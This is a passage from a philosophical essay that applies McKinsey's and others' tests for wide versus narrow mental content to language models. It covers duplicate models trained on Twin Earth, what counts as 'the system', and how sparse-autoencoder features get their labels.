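His other example, which is harder to dismiss, is the property of either thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 or thinking that Larry is a janitor. Dave has it because he is thinking that Larry is a janitor. Dave's duplicate lacks it, because he has met only someone who looks like Larry and he isn't thinking about arithmetic. The property is therefore wide by the duplicate test, although a person could have it just by thinking that 2 + 2 = 4. An externalist can reply that nobody would regard this disjunction as a kind of mental state, and restrict the test to properties that could be one. That seems reasonable, but then the test can't identify kinds of mental state by itself.

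McKinsey mainly objects that the test makes externalism too weak to be interesting. He says he knows of no philosopher who has denied that some thoughts can differ between duplicates. This is fair for thoughts about particular people and places, since Kim accepted the point about Vienna while defending the dependence of the mental on the physical. It is much less fair for thoughts about water and arthritis. Crane denied that Burge's patient has different concepts in the two situations, so a claim about *which* thoughts differ between duplicates can be controversial.

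McKinsey also says that Twin Earth is interesting because of the apparent explanation of why the twins' thoughts differ. He is right that the difference alone isn't enough, but he assumes that the explanation must concern the meanings of words, and it needn't. Gerken distinguishes a negative and a positive form of anti-individualism. The negative form says that a full account of someone's physical and phenomenal states and dispositions that doesn't mention what they are about leaves many of his mental states unspecified. The positive form adds that relations to the physical or social world partly constitute the natures of those mental states. We can use the duplicate test to check the negative claim, and constitutive dependence would explain why that claim is true. Matthen doesn't think the question of whether duplicates can differ mentally is central to Burge's position. If he is right,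 the test is best treated as evidence for Burge's view and not as a definition of it.

### Dependence that belongs to particular concepts

In 1998 Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye tried to keep the dependence metaphysical while limiting it to particular concepts. McKinsey replied to them at length.

Many philosophers hold that a name contributes only its bearer to the content of a thought. On that view, if Jones is thinking that Cicero is an orator, the content of his thought is a singular proposition, one that has Cicero himself as a constituent. McLaughlin and Tye agree that it is a conceptual truth that a thought with this content requires Cicero to exist. As McKinsey reads them, however, they deny that the sentence "Jones is thinking that Cicero is an orator" means or implies that Jones's thought has this content. It means only that his thought involves the concept of Cicero. Jones can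 know this by reflection, but he can't deduce from it that Cicero existed. If Cicero did exist, though, any thought of that type must have Cicero in its content, as a matter of metaphysical necessity. Thoughts about numbers don't involve the concept of Cicero, so they have no such connection with him, and the view avoids making every thought wide.

McKinsey replies that this leaves externalism without its supporting evidence, which comes from how names like "Larry" and "Cicero" work in such sentences. If the sentence doesn't mean that Jones's thought is about that man, its truth gives us no reason to call the thought wide.

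He also asks what type of thought the sentence ascribes. If the type includes the singular proposition, the sentence implies that Cicero exists after all. If the type includes only a way of thinking about him, such as "the greatest Roman senator during the Republic", it looks narrow, because that description might fit Brutus in another possible world.

McKinsey thinks that appealing to the concept of Cicero doesn't help, because any necessary tie between a concept and an outside object has to be conceptual. He suspects that McLaughlin and Tye have confused having the concept of Cicero, which is wide, with having whatever concept the word "Cicero" expresses, which is narrow.

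This is a strong objection to McLaughlin and Tye's account of what the sentence about Jones means, but it is less successful in showing that the kind of dependence they want is unintelligible. Suppose that the name Jones uses is a particular word whose history goes back to people who knew Cicero, and that a word with another origin would be a different word, even if it were spelled the same. Then Jones's word couldn't have existed without Cicero, although Jones couldn't discover this by examining the word or what he associates with it.

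This brings back the problem of Oscar's mother for McLaughlin and Tye. The word "seven" also has a history, and by the same reasoning it couldn't have existed without the people who first used it, so thoughts involving the word would depend on those people. To explain why Cicero matters to one concept but forgotten speakers don't matter to the other, McLaughlin and Tye would need Burge's distinction between what a thing needs in order to exist and what makes it the kind of thing it is.

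### Thoughts about things that do not exist

Gerken calls the view that every thought requires an object the doctrine of ontological dependence, and argues that externalists can do without it. Examples like Cicero can make externalism seem to require this view.

Gerken rejects both of the options that Jessica Brown offered for someone whose word refers to nothing. On the first, the person only seems to himself to be having a thought. On the second, he thinks about the supposed object by means of a description. Someone who believes that there are unicorns in Kashmir may travel there to look for them, while someone who believes only that there are gnomes there has no reason to. It would be hard to explain this difference if neither person had a thought with a definite content. And if a child who is afraid of a monster under the bed only seemed to be having a thought, he would be mistaken about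 his own mind, when his mistake is surely about what is under the bed.

The appeal to descriptions does no better, because people pick up words from others without learning a description that singles out the thing. A teacher might tell a pupil that oxygen exists and say nothing more. Another teacher might do the same with phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning released. If the pupil acquires a concept without a description in the first case, Gerken sees no reason to say that the pupil needs one in the second. He proposes that in many such cases a person has a false thought with a definite content.

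Gerken then constructs a Twin Earth case in which neither planet contains phlogiston. Scientists on Earth believe that phlogiston plays a role in burning but not in rusting, and scientists on Twin Earth believe the reverse. Annika and her twin have each picked up the word "phlogiston" and know only that it names a substance of scientific interest. An externalist can argue that they have different concepts because each relies on how her own community uses the word. The twins are alike inside, and the difference in what they think can't come from phlogiston, which doesn't exist.

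The example shows that externalism and ontological dependence are separate claims, but not that externalism is true. Someone who sides with Crane about arthritis could say that Annika and her twin know so little about phlogiston that they share one very thin concept. Gerken also allows that demonstrative thoughts, such as "that elephant is pink" when there is no elephant, may need separate treatment. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* likewise separates the claim that duplicates can have different thoughts from the claim that a person can have certain concepts only after interacting with the things they apply to.

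Thoughts about water may be a case where one claim holds and the other doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways in which someone might come to think about water on Burge's view, including contact with it, communication with others and theorising about it. Suppose that even a solitary thinker could arrive at the concept by theorising. Thinking that water is wet would then not entail that anything outside the thinker exists, so Kim's definition would count it as internal. Yet Oscar has the thought and his twin doesn't. Thinking about water would resemble Lewis's property of being lonely or coexisting with six pigs, since a thing can have it alone but its surroundings can still determine whether it does. Burge would probably deny that a thinker with no environment at all could have the concept, but an externalist who accepts the duplicate test doesn't have to settle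 that question first.

### Two models with the same numbers

Kim's replica matches him at one moment but has a different past. Kim notes that we could also require a replica to match the original over a stretch of time. The paired models meet this stricter requirement, because their weights agree at every step of training, starting from θ₀. Kim was writing about organisms, but if the weights and activations are what is intrinsic to a model, the two models have been duplicates for as long as they have existed.

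Researchers on both planets labelled one direction "water". By the duplicate test, this direction is narrow if we describe it only as a list of numbers, wide if it represents the liquid in the rivers, and narrow if it represents only the word. A direction that tracked whether a bracket was still open would presumably be narrow however we described it, because brackets are the same on both planets. The test therefore doesn't make every state of a model wide. But whether the "water" direction is wide depends on what it represents, which the test can't determine.

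Gerken's phlogiston twins are harder to reproduce in machines. Chemists on the two planets would write different things about phlogiston, so the archives would match only if engineers removed every passage explaining either theory and left just the passing mentions. Two models trained on the remaining text would be in a position like Annika's, if a model can rely on a community's usage as she does.

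Kim would question how much a wide difference between the models could explain. He argued that every wide state that helps explain behaviour contains an internal state that can explain it equally well. A person turns a knob because he wants the burner on and believes that turning the knob will light it. Whether the belief is true affects whether the burner lights, but not whether he turns the knob. Likewise, the paired models produce the same strings from the same prompts, so a difference in what they refer to would not change their output. It could still affect whether the output was true. Suppose that both models receive the same description of a glass of XYZ and print "That is water". If their words refer as the Oscars' words do, the sentence is false when Earth's model prints it and true when the other model does.

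The duplicate test also detects differences that have nothing to do with content. Suppose the engineers on each planet cool their computers with liquid from a nearby river. The direction on Earth is then part of a model whose hardware is cooled by H₂O, and its counterpart is part of one whose hardware is cooled by XYZ. The coolant differs between the duplicates just as much as the liquid that the writers drank and described. But only the writers' liquid seems relevant to what the direction represents, because it affected the model through what people wrote about it. The coolant would have cooled the hardware in the same way if the model had been trained entirely on chess games.

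## Does metaphysical dependence hold trivially of every state of an AI system?

McKinsey's charge of triviality starts from the claim that no human being could have existed without their parents. For a language model, the counterparts of parents might be the factory that made its chips, the engineers who trained it, and the people who wrote its training text. If an AI system could not have existed without some of these, every state it is ever in entails that they exist, whatever the state is about. McKinsey didn't discuss machines, and nobody seems to have published a machine version of his argument, so the one below is extrapolated from his.

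Let *a* be an AI system and S any state it can be in. Ea means that *a* exists, and Oya means, as before, that *y* is a contingent object outside *a*. The argument is then

□(Ea → ∃y Oya)
□(Sa → Ea)
therefore □(Sa → ∃y Oya).

The second premise holds because a thing has to exist to be in a state. Whether the first premise holds depends on which thing we mean by "the system", and it also requires that Kripke's thesis about origins, or something like it, be true of artefacts.

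### The origins of tables and chips

Kripke's thesis applies to objects as well as people. *Essentialism*, a paper on whether essences are metaphysical or psychological, describes the general claim, origin essentialism, as the view that an object could not have had a radically different origin from its actual one. Kripke's example of an artefact is a wooden table. He allows that tables can be made of other materials but denies that this particular table could have been (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). By the same reasoning, a factory could have made a chip to the same design from different silicon, but that would have been a different chip.

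Philosophers have found this plausible but hard to prove. Justin (2023) finds gaps in the standard reconstruction of Kripke's argument and argues that two attempts to fill them fail. Many people feel that they would never have existed if their parents had not got together, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Essential vs. Accidental Properties* caution that this intuition doesn't straightforwardly support origin essentialism. One reason may be that the intuition is about what *would* have happened, rather than what *could* have happened, which is what the thesis concerns. For example, if a guest had missed the last train, she would have stayed the night, but she could have taken a taxi.

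In the 2016 version of those notes, Robertson and Atkins describe a puzzle about small differences. Suppose a carpenter makes two tables to the same plan from two separate lots of wood. The first table could surely have contained a splinter of different wood. If it had, it could have contained one more, and so on. If whatever is possibly possible is possible, enough of these steps lead to a world where the first table is the only one made to that plan from a certain lot of wood halfway between the original two. The same reasoning leads to a world where the second table is the only one made to that plan from the halfway lot. If we also assume that the same wood and plan could only ever produce one particular table, it follows that the two tables are the same table, which is false.

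Anyone who holds that a model could not have existed without its training data faces a similar puzzle. Replacing one document in an archive of billions seems too small a change to produce a different model, but enough replacements would produce a completely different archive.

Even if we grant Kripke's thesis, it supports the machine argument less than it supported the argument about Oscar. Oscar's mother is a separate person, but a table's wood is part of the table, and McKinsey's definition ignores a thing's own parts. The silicon in a chip therefore doesn't count as an outside object. To make every state of the chip wide, we would need to show that the chip could not have existed without something outside it, such as the factory or the rest of the wafer it came from. Kripke's claim is about the original material, and it isn't obvious that the same silicon, arranged in the same way by another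 factory, would have been a different chip.

### Four things that "the system" could be

Philosophers have recently begun to ask what a language model is as an individual, mostly to work out which thing, if any, might have a mind or deserve protection. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare the model itself, the hardware running it, and the model as it takes part in a single conversation, along with two newer proposals based on personas. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), an experiment on whether changing a model's statements about itself changes its behaviour, uses five candidates: the weights, one running process, the whole model family, a goal and a set of preferences. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a scheme with six, including a character and a system with its surrounding software. Beckmann and Butlin think there may be no single clearly correct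 answer. McKinsey's test requires only that a thing have a boundary, so we can apply it to each candidate without deciding whether any of them thinks.

The most tangible choice is a particular set of chips running the model. This has known problems as an account of what users talk to, because a provider may process successive steps of a conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may handle several conversations at once. Neither fact matters much to McKinsey's test, since a scattered set of chips can still be one object for his purposes. The set could not exist without its chips, but they are parts of it rather than external to it.

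The answer changes if the system is the process running on the chips rather than the chips themselves. A process has to happen in something, so every state of it requires an object that is neither the process nor a stage of it. But this is the way a dance depends on dancers, and an internalist has no reason to deny that kind of dependence.

Now take the weights as a pattern, which engineers can copy from one machine to another as a publisher copies a novel. Chalmers rejects this as the thing we talk to, according to Beckmann and Butlin, because a model in this sense is abstract, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have a coherent character. What matters here is whether the pattern could have existed without its training data, and it seems that it could. Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion parameters. If each is stored in 16 bits, the chance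 of getting all of them right by flipping coins is one in 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion, a number with some 337 billion digits. That will never happen, but metaphysical entailment rules out only what is impossible, and this is merely improbable. (Whether weights that arose by chance would represent anything is a separate matter.)

The numbers that engineers got by training a model on Earth's archive could have come from somewhere else. Someone might object that the model trained on Earth's archive obviously could not exist without that archive, but this confuses the model with a description of it. When astronomers counted nine planets, nine was the number of the planets, but the Routledge Encyclopedia points out that the solar system could have developed differently and nine would still have been nine.

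In the case of the paired models, the same weights arose on both Earth and Twin Earth. If a system is nothing more than a pattern of weights, then the two models are one system with two histories. An externalist who holds that they represent different things must then attribute the difference to particular copies of the pattern, or to the pattern in relation to one history or the other, rather than to the pattern alone.

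The pattern also needs a computer to produce any output. It is a mathematical fact about the weights that a given prompt would produce certain activations, and this fact requires no hardware. But an internal state can help produce an output only if a computer runs the model, and that computer is not part of the abstract pattern. Every state of the pattern that helps produce an output is therefore wide by McKinsey's definition, for a reason unrelated to training data or content.

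A conversation is harder to locate. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that our interlocutors are virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than abstract models or pieces of hardware. He credits them with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have real minds. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post defending a similar view, borrows his comparison with the shopping cart on a retail website. Servers around the world implement the cart, but customers can rely on it to hold what they put in it, and people don't call it unreal because it has no single location.

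Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through the conversation. He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where the patient sees a new doctor each time. The doctors are still different people, even though each reads a full transcript of the earlier appointments. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a transformer carries much more than a transcript from one token to the next. It computes and stores vectors at each position, and attention heads read them at later positions. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 heads in each of 80 layers at 100 earlier positions. That makes 64,000 links, each carrying a list of 128 numbers. They conclude that the virtual instance, meaning one model running on one conversation, is the best of the existing candidates. Chalmers prefers the thread, which can survive a switch from one model to another partway through.

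Their reply makes it more plausible that a conversation has some internal unity, though a large flow of information doesn't by itself show that one individual is present throughout. To apply McKinsey's test, we also need to know what a conversation is. If it is a run of a model on a certain string of text, it requires some hardware but no user, because a random number generator could have produced the string. But in the ordinary sense, a conversation with Anna requires Anna. The same difficulty arises for characters. Birch compares chatbot characters to Frodo, and someone who thinks that Frodo could not have existed without Tolkien might think that a chatbot's character could not have existed without the company that designed it. But if the character is a region of the model's activation space, as in Beckmann and Butlin's persona proposals, then, like the weights, it doesn't require a designer.

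The deployed product consists of a model and the software around it, including tools such as a calculator or web search and a store of documents it can consult. The company is not part of the product, but a product arguably has to be somebody's product. *This Is So Claude!* describes a theory on which an AI system of a given functional kind remains the same artefact as long as its trustworthiness profile, a set of operational commitments, does not change, whatever hardware it runs on. If commitments require someone to make them, such an artefact could not exist without its maker. The product could still exist without its training data, since a company can replace the model and go on selling the same product.

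| What the system is | What has to exist if it does | Is any of this outside the system? | Does it need its actual training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular chips running the model | The chips | No, unless their factory was essential to them | No |
| The weights as a pattern | Nothing contingent, but any run requires a computer | The computer is | No |
| One conversation or character | Hardware running some model, and perhaps a user or designer | A user or designer would be, and so is the hardware unless we count it as a part | No, unless a character is tied to the way its designers made it |
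| The product with its tools and documents | Its components, and perhaps the company behind it | The company is | No |

### A computer alone in its universe

If a row of the table gives an outside object, the machine argument has its first premise, at least for that sort of system. That premise is not enough to make a state wide by McKinsey's 2002 definition, which covers every possible subject, not just the ones that exist. A property is narrow if even one possible subject could have it while nothing else existed. So even if every chip on Earth needed its factory, the states of those chips would be wide only if no possible machine could be in them while nothing else existed.

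We can imagine a computer with a battery and a small screen that formed by chance in an otherwise empty universe. The numbers in its memory happen to match the weights of the paired models, and next to them is a string of text with an unclosed bracket. When the computer runs, it performs the same arithmetic as its counterparts on the two planets, gets the same high value along the direction that tracks open brackets, and displays a closing bracket. None of this requires anything outside the machine. Having a high value along that direction is therefore a narrow property, so the metaphysical test does not count every state of an AI system as wide.

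McKinsey called it "contentious and unjustified" to assume that a thinker could have any psychological property in such isolation. That caution is reasonable for minds, since nobody knows everything that thinking requires, but much less reasonable for a transformer, because engineers know what running one requires. A working computer gives off heat, so it would soon be accompanied by radiation. This doesn't rule out the isolated case, because the definition uses possibility in the widest sense, including worlds with other laws of physics. Even in our world, the computer could have some of its states before any radiation had left it.

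The representation of water might differ from the bracket state. The lone computer has the direction that researchers on both planets labelled "water", but its universe has never contained rivers or people to write about them. If no solitary machine could represent H₂O, then representing H₂O is wide by the same definition that makes the bracket state narrow. The test would then separate wide machine states from narrow ones, which McKinsey said it could not do for thoughts.

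Chalmers's view of what we talk to complicates this. If beliefs, or quasi-beliefs, belong to virtual entities such as threads, then even a computer alone in the world is something other than the subject, because the computer is not the thread running on it. Every state of the thread requires a computer, so every such state is wide, and metaphysical dependence again holds trivially. A defender of the metaphysical reading could reply by adding whatever physical thing realises the subject to McKinsey's list of exceptions. Derek Shiller's approach, as Beckmann and Butlin describe it, gives a reason for this. He recommends first identifying the pattern of activity that matters, then using it to determine which hardware is involved, however scattered. The addition seems fair to internalists, who do not regard a person's brain as part of her surroundings.

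A more serious reply is that the lone computer has no thoughts. McKinsey's definition applies to persons and psychological properties, and if the computer has no psychological properties, the example can't show that any psychological property is narrow.

If the reason is that no machine can think, then no AI system has psychological properties of either sort, and a test that applies only to persons does not apply to AI systems. We would have to reword the test to cover systems and their internal states before asking whether it is trivial, and the lone computer is a good example for the reworded test.

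Someone might instead hold, as Donald Davidson's views suggest, that machines can think but solitary ones cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his thought experiment about Swampman, an exact replica of Davidson that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Davidson held that the replica would have no thoughts, although it would behave just as he did. He also held that a creature can think only if it interacts with a second creature and with surroundings they share, and he called this interaction triangulation. On this view, even the thought that 2 + 2 = 4 requires outside objects.

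If Davidson is right, every thought passes the metaphysical test, so the test does not distinguish between thoughts. But that result would be controversial. McKinsey complained that nobody would dare disagree with an externalist who adopted the metaphysical definition, but Descartes would certainly have disagreed with Davidson, as would anyone who believes that a thought's content comes from its computational role. The encyclopedia points out that Davidson does not explain why we should accept his verdict on Swampman. His premise also does not apply to the bracket state, since a direction in a network can track open brackets and affect the output whether or not the network thinks. So metaphysical dependence does not hold trivially of internal states in the engineer's sense, and the claim that it holds trivially of thoughts depends on a premise at least as contentious as externalism.

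### Where an AI system ends

The lone computer is an easy case because nothing exists outside it. A commercial system is connected to other people's servers, so it is less clear what counts as outside. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, argues that philosophers have the same problem with human beings. They define internalism as the view that what a person thinks always depends only on properties intrinsic to the thinker, but she argues that no account of "intrinsic to the thinker" classifies the familiar positions as internalist or externalist in the way philosophers already do.

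If intrinsic properties are defined as the physical properties within a person's skin, then externalism is the view that these properties do not fix what the person thinks. But Descartes, the standard example of an internalist, believed that no physical properties fix what a person thinks, so this definition makes him an externalist.

We can solve that problem by dropping the word "physical" and keeping the skin as the boundary, but an example from Katalin Farkas raises another. In 1750, one twin has meningitis. The other, on Twin Earth, has a disease with the same symptoms and name but caused by a different bacterium. If the Oscars have different thoughts about "water", these twins should have different thoughts about "meningitis". But the bacteria are inside the twins' skulls, so on the spatial account an internalist could accept the example without giving anything up. That can't be right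 if the example has the same force as Putnam's.

Farkas concludes that the internal is whatever makes a difference to how things appear to the thinker. Gertler replies that this makes externalism incompatible with self-knowledge by definition, although most externalists believe the two are compatible and have argued for it. She also considers what she calls the Thinker Criterion, which says that a property is intrinsic when having it does not entail the existence of any concrete thing wholly distinct from the thinker. This is close to McKinsey's and Kim's definitions. Gertler grants that the criterion may be accurate, and it classifies Descartes correctly, but she finds it uninformative because we have to know where the thinker ends before we can say what is wholly distinct from the thinker.

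Asking about the thought instead of the thinker doesn't avoid the problem, because we would then need to say what is intrinsic to a thought. Gertler concludes that there is no single thesis of externalism or internalism, and that philosophers should either turn to better-defined questions or first settle what counts as part of the thinker.

Farkas's example has a close parallel in machines. Suppose two servers produce identical error messages, one because of a cracked joint on a circuit board and the other because of a failing capacitor. The model on each server prints a report about "the memory fault". If the hidden nature of a liquid can affect what a word refers to, the hidden nature of a fault presumably can too, even though the fault is inside the server's case.

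The prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers, is also inside the case. A user wrote it somewhere else, but the machine keeps it in memory and computes activations from it. If we count only the weights as intrinsic and treat the prompt as part of the surroundings, two runs of the same weights on different prompts are duplicates with different activations. By the duplicate test, every activation that varies with the prompt is then wide, including the one that tracks open brackets. This is another way to make a test for wideness trivial, and it doesn't depend on any view about origins. Counting the activations as intrinsic avoids it. Farkas's criterion doesn't help us choose between these boundaries, because nobody knows whether anything appears to a language model.

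Many products also have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches for passages to copy into the prompt. It resembles the notebook in an example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember. Clark and Chalmers argue that the entries partly constitute his beliefs because they do for him what memory does for other people. By Gertler's Thinker Criterion, a notebook that is part of Otto is not wholly distinct from him, so a belief that depends on it may still be narrow. Similarly, a state that depends on a retrieval store may be narrow if the system is the whole product. If the system is one run of the model, the store is a separate object and a state that requires it is wide, even though the documents and computations are the same.

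In *Whither internalism?*, Bartlett argues that internalists don't need to defend the skin as a boundary. In a story by Daniel Dennett, Dennett's brain stays in a laboratory in Houston and controls his body by radio while the body goes to retrieve a warhead buried beneath Tulsa. Bartlett thinks the distance between them doesn't threaten internalism. He thinks internalists can also accept Otto's notebook, because their objection is to the claim that outside facts determine content. He compares content to the value of a dollar bill, which a central bank could halve without altering the bill or removing it from anyone's wallet.

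The comparison also fits a retrieval store. Suppose a store contains the note "The spare key is under the blue pot." A company could move the store from the next rack to another continent without changing what the note is about. Counting the store as part of the system makes the note internal, but doesn't explain why the note is about one particular pot and not an identical one next door.

Tools make the system's boundary even harder to draw. A calculator program is easy to regard as a component, but a search tool gives access to pages that belong to thousands of other people. If everything the tool can reach is part of the system, then even a state that depends on this morning's newspaper is narrow. If none of it is, every state that requires a search result is wide. An engineer could therefore change whether the same state counts as narrow or wide by drawing the boundary differently.

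Gertler is right, then, that "intrinsic" has no single meaning for an AI system. Externalism can still have definite implications for such a system, because in some cases the answer is the same wherever we draw the system's boundary. No sensible boundary around either of the paired models includes the rivers that people wrote about before 1750. We can specify that the two systems have the same weights, prompts, activations and stored documents, and then ask whether their states could still represent different things, which is the kind of well-defined question Gertler recommends. The comparison needs more care if the models use tools, because a sensor that analysed river water would give different readings on the two planets, and the models would no longer be duplicates once they received those readings.

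## Does the conceptual reading fit the way AI states are described?

McKinsey tests for wideness by examining the words we use to ascribe a thought. "Dave thinks that Larry is a janitor" passes because it implies that Larry exists. We can apply this test to an AI system without deciding where the system ends. We only need to work out what would follow if what people say about its states were right.

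### Bridges, unicorns and water

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported finding a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. Chalmers writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that both passages mentioning the bridge and pictures of it activated the unit. When the researchers amplified the unit, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. It is natural to say that the unit represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

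If McKinsey is right about ordinary names, this sentence implies that the bridge exists, just as the sentence about Dave implies that Larry exists. But the implication comes from the name, not from the word "represents".

Suppose researchers find a direction that is highly active on stories about unicorns, and pushing the activations along it makes the model write about horses with a single horn. They would say that the direction represents unicorns, with as much reason as in the bridge case. There are no unicorns, so "represents unicorns" can't imply that there are. "Represents bridges" has the same grammar, so it doesn't imply that there are bridges. "Represents" is like "is looking for" in this respect, since a child can look for a unicorn even though none exist. "Is riding" is different, because a child can only ride something that exists.

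Researchers have described real networks in this way. Chalmers discusses work from 2021 in which Belinda Li and colleagues gave a network sentences about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest". They then trained probes, classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to recover facts such as whether the chest contained the key. If the network did represent the key as being in the chest, it did so even though no chest existed.

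Researchers seem to use "represents" in a sense that lets a state represent something that doesn't exist. In a stricter sense that ruled this out, the unicorn direction would represent nothing, and a researcher who wanted to label a feature "Homer" would first have to find out whether the poet existed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the strict sense, since it defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about things external to the system. But it allows those things to be properties and propositions. The property of being a unicorn doesn't require any unicorns, so even this definition doesn't make "represents unicorns" wide in McKinsey's sense.

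"The model believes that water is wet" has the same that-clause as the sentence about Oscar, and implies the same things about the outside world. On McKinsey's account of "water", it implies that the human inhabitants of Earth exist but not that water does. The verb "believes" also implies that the model can have beliefs. Someone who thinks that machines have no minds will reject the sentence for that reason, whatever they think about water.

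A more cautious researcher might say only that a direction "is active on text that mentions bridges". If this reports an experiment, it implies that there was some text, but not that there were any bridges. It could also mean that the direction *would* be active on such text. In that case there needn't be any text either, and the description could fit even the computer alone in its universe. But a string of letters mentions something only if people use it to do so. The texts used to test the model on Twin Earth contain the string "water" but mention only XYZ. So "was active on text that mentioned water" is true of Earth's model and false of its counterpart, even though both received the same strings. To avoid this dependence on how people use words, the researcher would have to describe the text by its spelling.

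Many of the labels in use are this cautious. Grindrod's *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) lists a random sample of 25 feature descriptions from Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. Eight begin with "references to", as in "references to salt in various contexts", and others concern legal citations or the "namespace" keyword in computer code. One, for references to mystical or spiritual experiences, could be accurate even if nobody had ever had such an experience. None of the 25 contains the name of a person or place, and McKinsey's case for wideness is strongest for such names. The sample is small, and Claude 3 Sonnet had units for Rosalind Franklin and for just over half of London's boroughs, but the conceptual reading probably makes only a minority of feature labels wide.

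### How a feature gets its name

The bridge unit and Grindrod's examples come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a very large stock. For a list of activations h, the autoencoder looks for a list of feature strengths z that makes

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible. The columns of W are the directions. The first term measures how badly the combination reproduces h, and the second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, so a larger λ discourages the use of many features at once. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time.

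The units come without names. To name one, a researcher usually collects the passages on which it is most active and asks a language model what they have in common. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes the usual way of scoring the resulting description, in which a second language model uses it to predict how active the unit will be on other texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also generates such descriptions and checks them with an AI judge, which is instructed to treat the words on which activation peaks as the primary evidence and the surrounding text as context.

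In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined how some features had come to be called "reasoning features". Earlier researchers had compared a feature's activity on step-by-step reasoning with its activity on other text, and had taken a large difference as a sign that the feature encoded reasoning. Ma and colleagues repeated this procedure in 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. They kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d, which is the difference between a feature's average activity on the two kinds of text divided by their pooled standard deviation.

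They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary web text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, counting small effects. In the 14 configurations that the paper reports in most detail, the effect was large (a d of at least 0.8) for between 23 and 66 of the 100 features.

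Ma and colleagues ran another test on 248 of the remaining features. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what pattern each feature was responding to. They then used it to write text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that the pattern was removed. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out".

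The test was strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The Golden Gate Bridge unit might fail a similar test, because other bridges can activate it. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning may be spread over many features. Their results are strong evidence that the label "reasoning" was wrong for most of the features they tested, but not that the models don't reason.

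They offer a mathematical explanation that may also apply to words like "water". Suppose that the activations on a piece of reasoning are

h = a v₁ + b g,

where v₁ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is a random vector spread over k − 1 other directions, which stands for the many ways of writing out the same reasoning. The autoencoder's penalty wipes out most of the small entries that g needs, whereas the single large entry for the cue can survive it. With u = λ√(k−1)/(2b), Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of what the autoencoder keeps from the second part is at most

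b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u,

which shrinks very quickly as k grows. This is a simplified model of what an autoencoder does. But the word "water" is also a recurring cue, and there are many ways of writing about the liquid without using it. If the same bias operates there, an autoencoder will find a direction for the word more easily than a direction for the liquid.

Before naming a feature, researchers know how active it was on certain passages and perhaps how the output changed when they altered it. The name adds a prediction about other passages and a claim about what all of them have in common. In *Position*, a paper on the causal evidence that such claims need, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that a description's good score supports only the prediction. It shows that the description distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, but not that the feature corresponds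 to the named concept. They also cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that descriptions can score well even on random structure.

### Vehicles, contents and labels

The word "feature" is part of the difficulty. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use it both for a component of the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. They recommend philosophers' distinction between vehicle and content because it separates questions that need different research. One question, about contents, is whether language models represent causal facts about real things or only the grammar and distribution of words. Another, about vehicles, is when a model represents something with a single neuron rather than a direction across many neurons. Researchers could answer the question about vehicles without making progress on the one about contents.

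Grindrod gives an example of how easily people confuse parts of a representation with parts of its meaning. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many of the columns will be the same, and we could recombine them to make other words. The printed words would share these parts, but the columns wouldn't be parts of what the words mean. In the same way, an autoencoder can rebuild a model's activations from a set of directions even if those directions aren't units of meaning. Grindrod allows that people's ability to interpret so many of the directions is some evidence that they are units of meaning.

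The distinction also shows a risk in applying McKinsey's test to machines, which is that a description of an internal state might be wide only because of the label a researcher chose. "This pebble weighs the same as Larry's watch" implies that Larry has a watch, but the pebble's weight doesn't depend on Larry. Similarly, a researcher on Earth who labels a direction "water" is using an English word whose meaning, on McKinsey's account, involves the inhabitants of Earth. Her description would therefore be wide even if the direction itself didn't depend on Earth.

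The obvious reply is that a label can be true or false of the state it describes, just as the pebble either does or doesn't weigh the same as the watch. Grindrod discusses a feature that an automatic description linked to words for physical actions involving force or effort. The passages that activated it most included phrases like "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", and he concluded that the feature was for verbs that apply to body parts. If he is right, the first label was inaccurate, so labelling isn't just a matter of the researcher's choice of words.

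We can test whether a feature is for the Golden Gate Bridge or only for its name. If it is for the bridge, it should be active on a description of the bridge that doesn't name it, and inactive when "Golden Gate Bridge" is the name of a quiz team. Its response to pictures is already evidence against its being only for the name, unless the pictures had captions.

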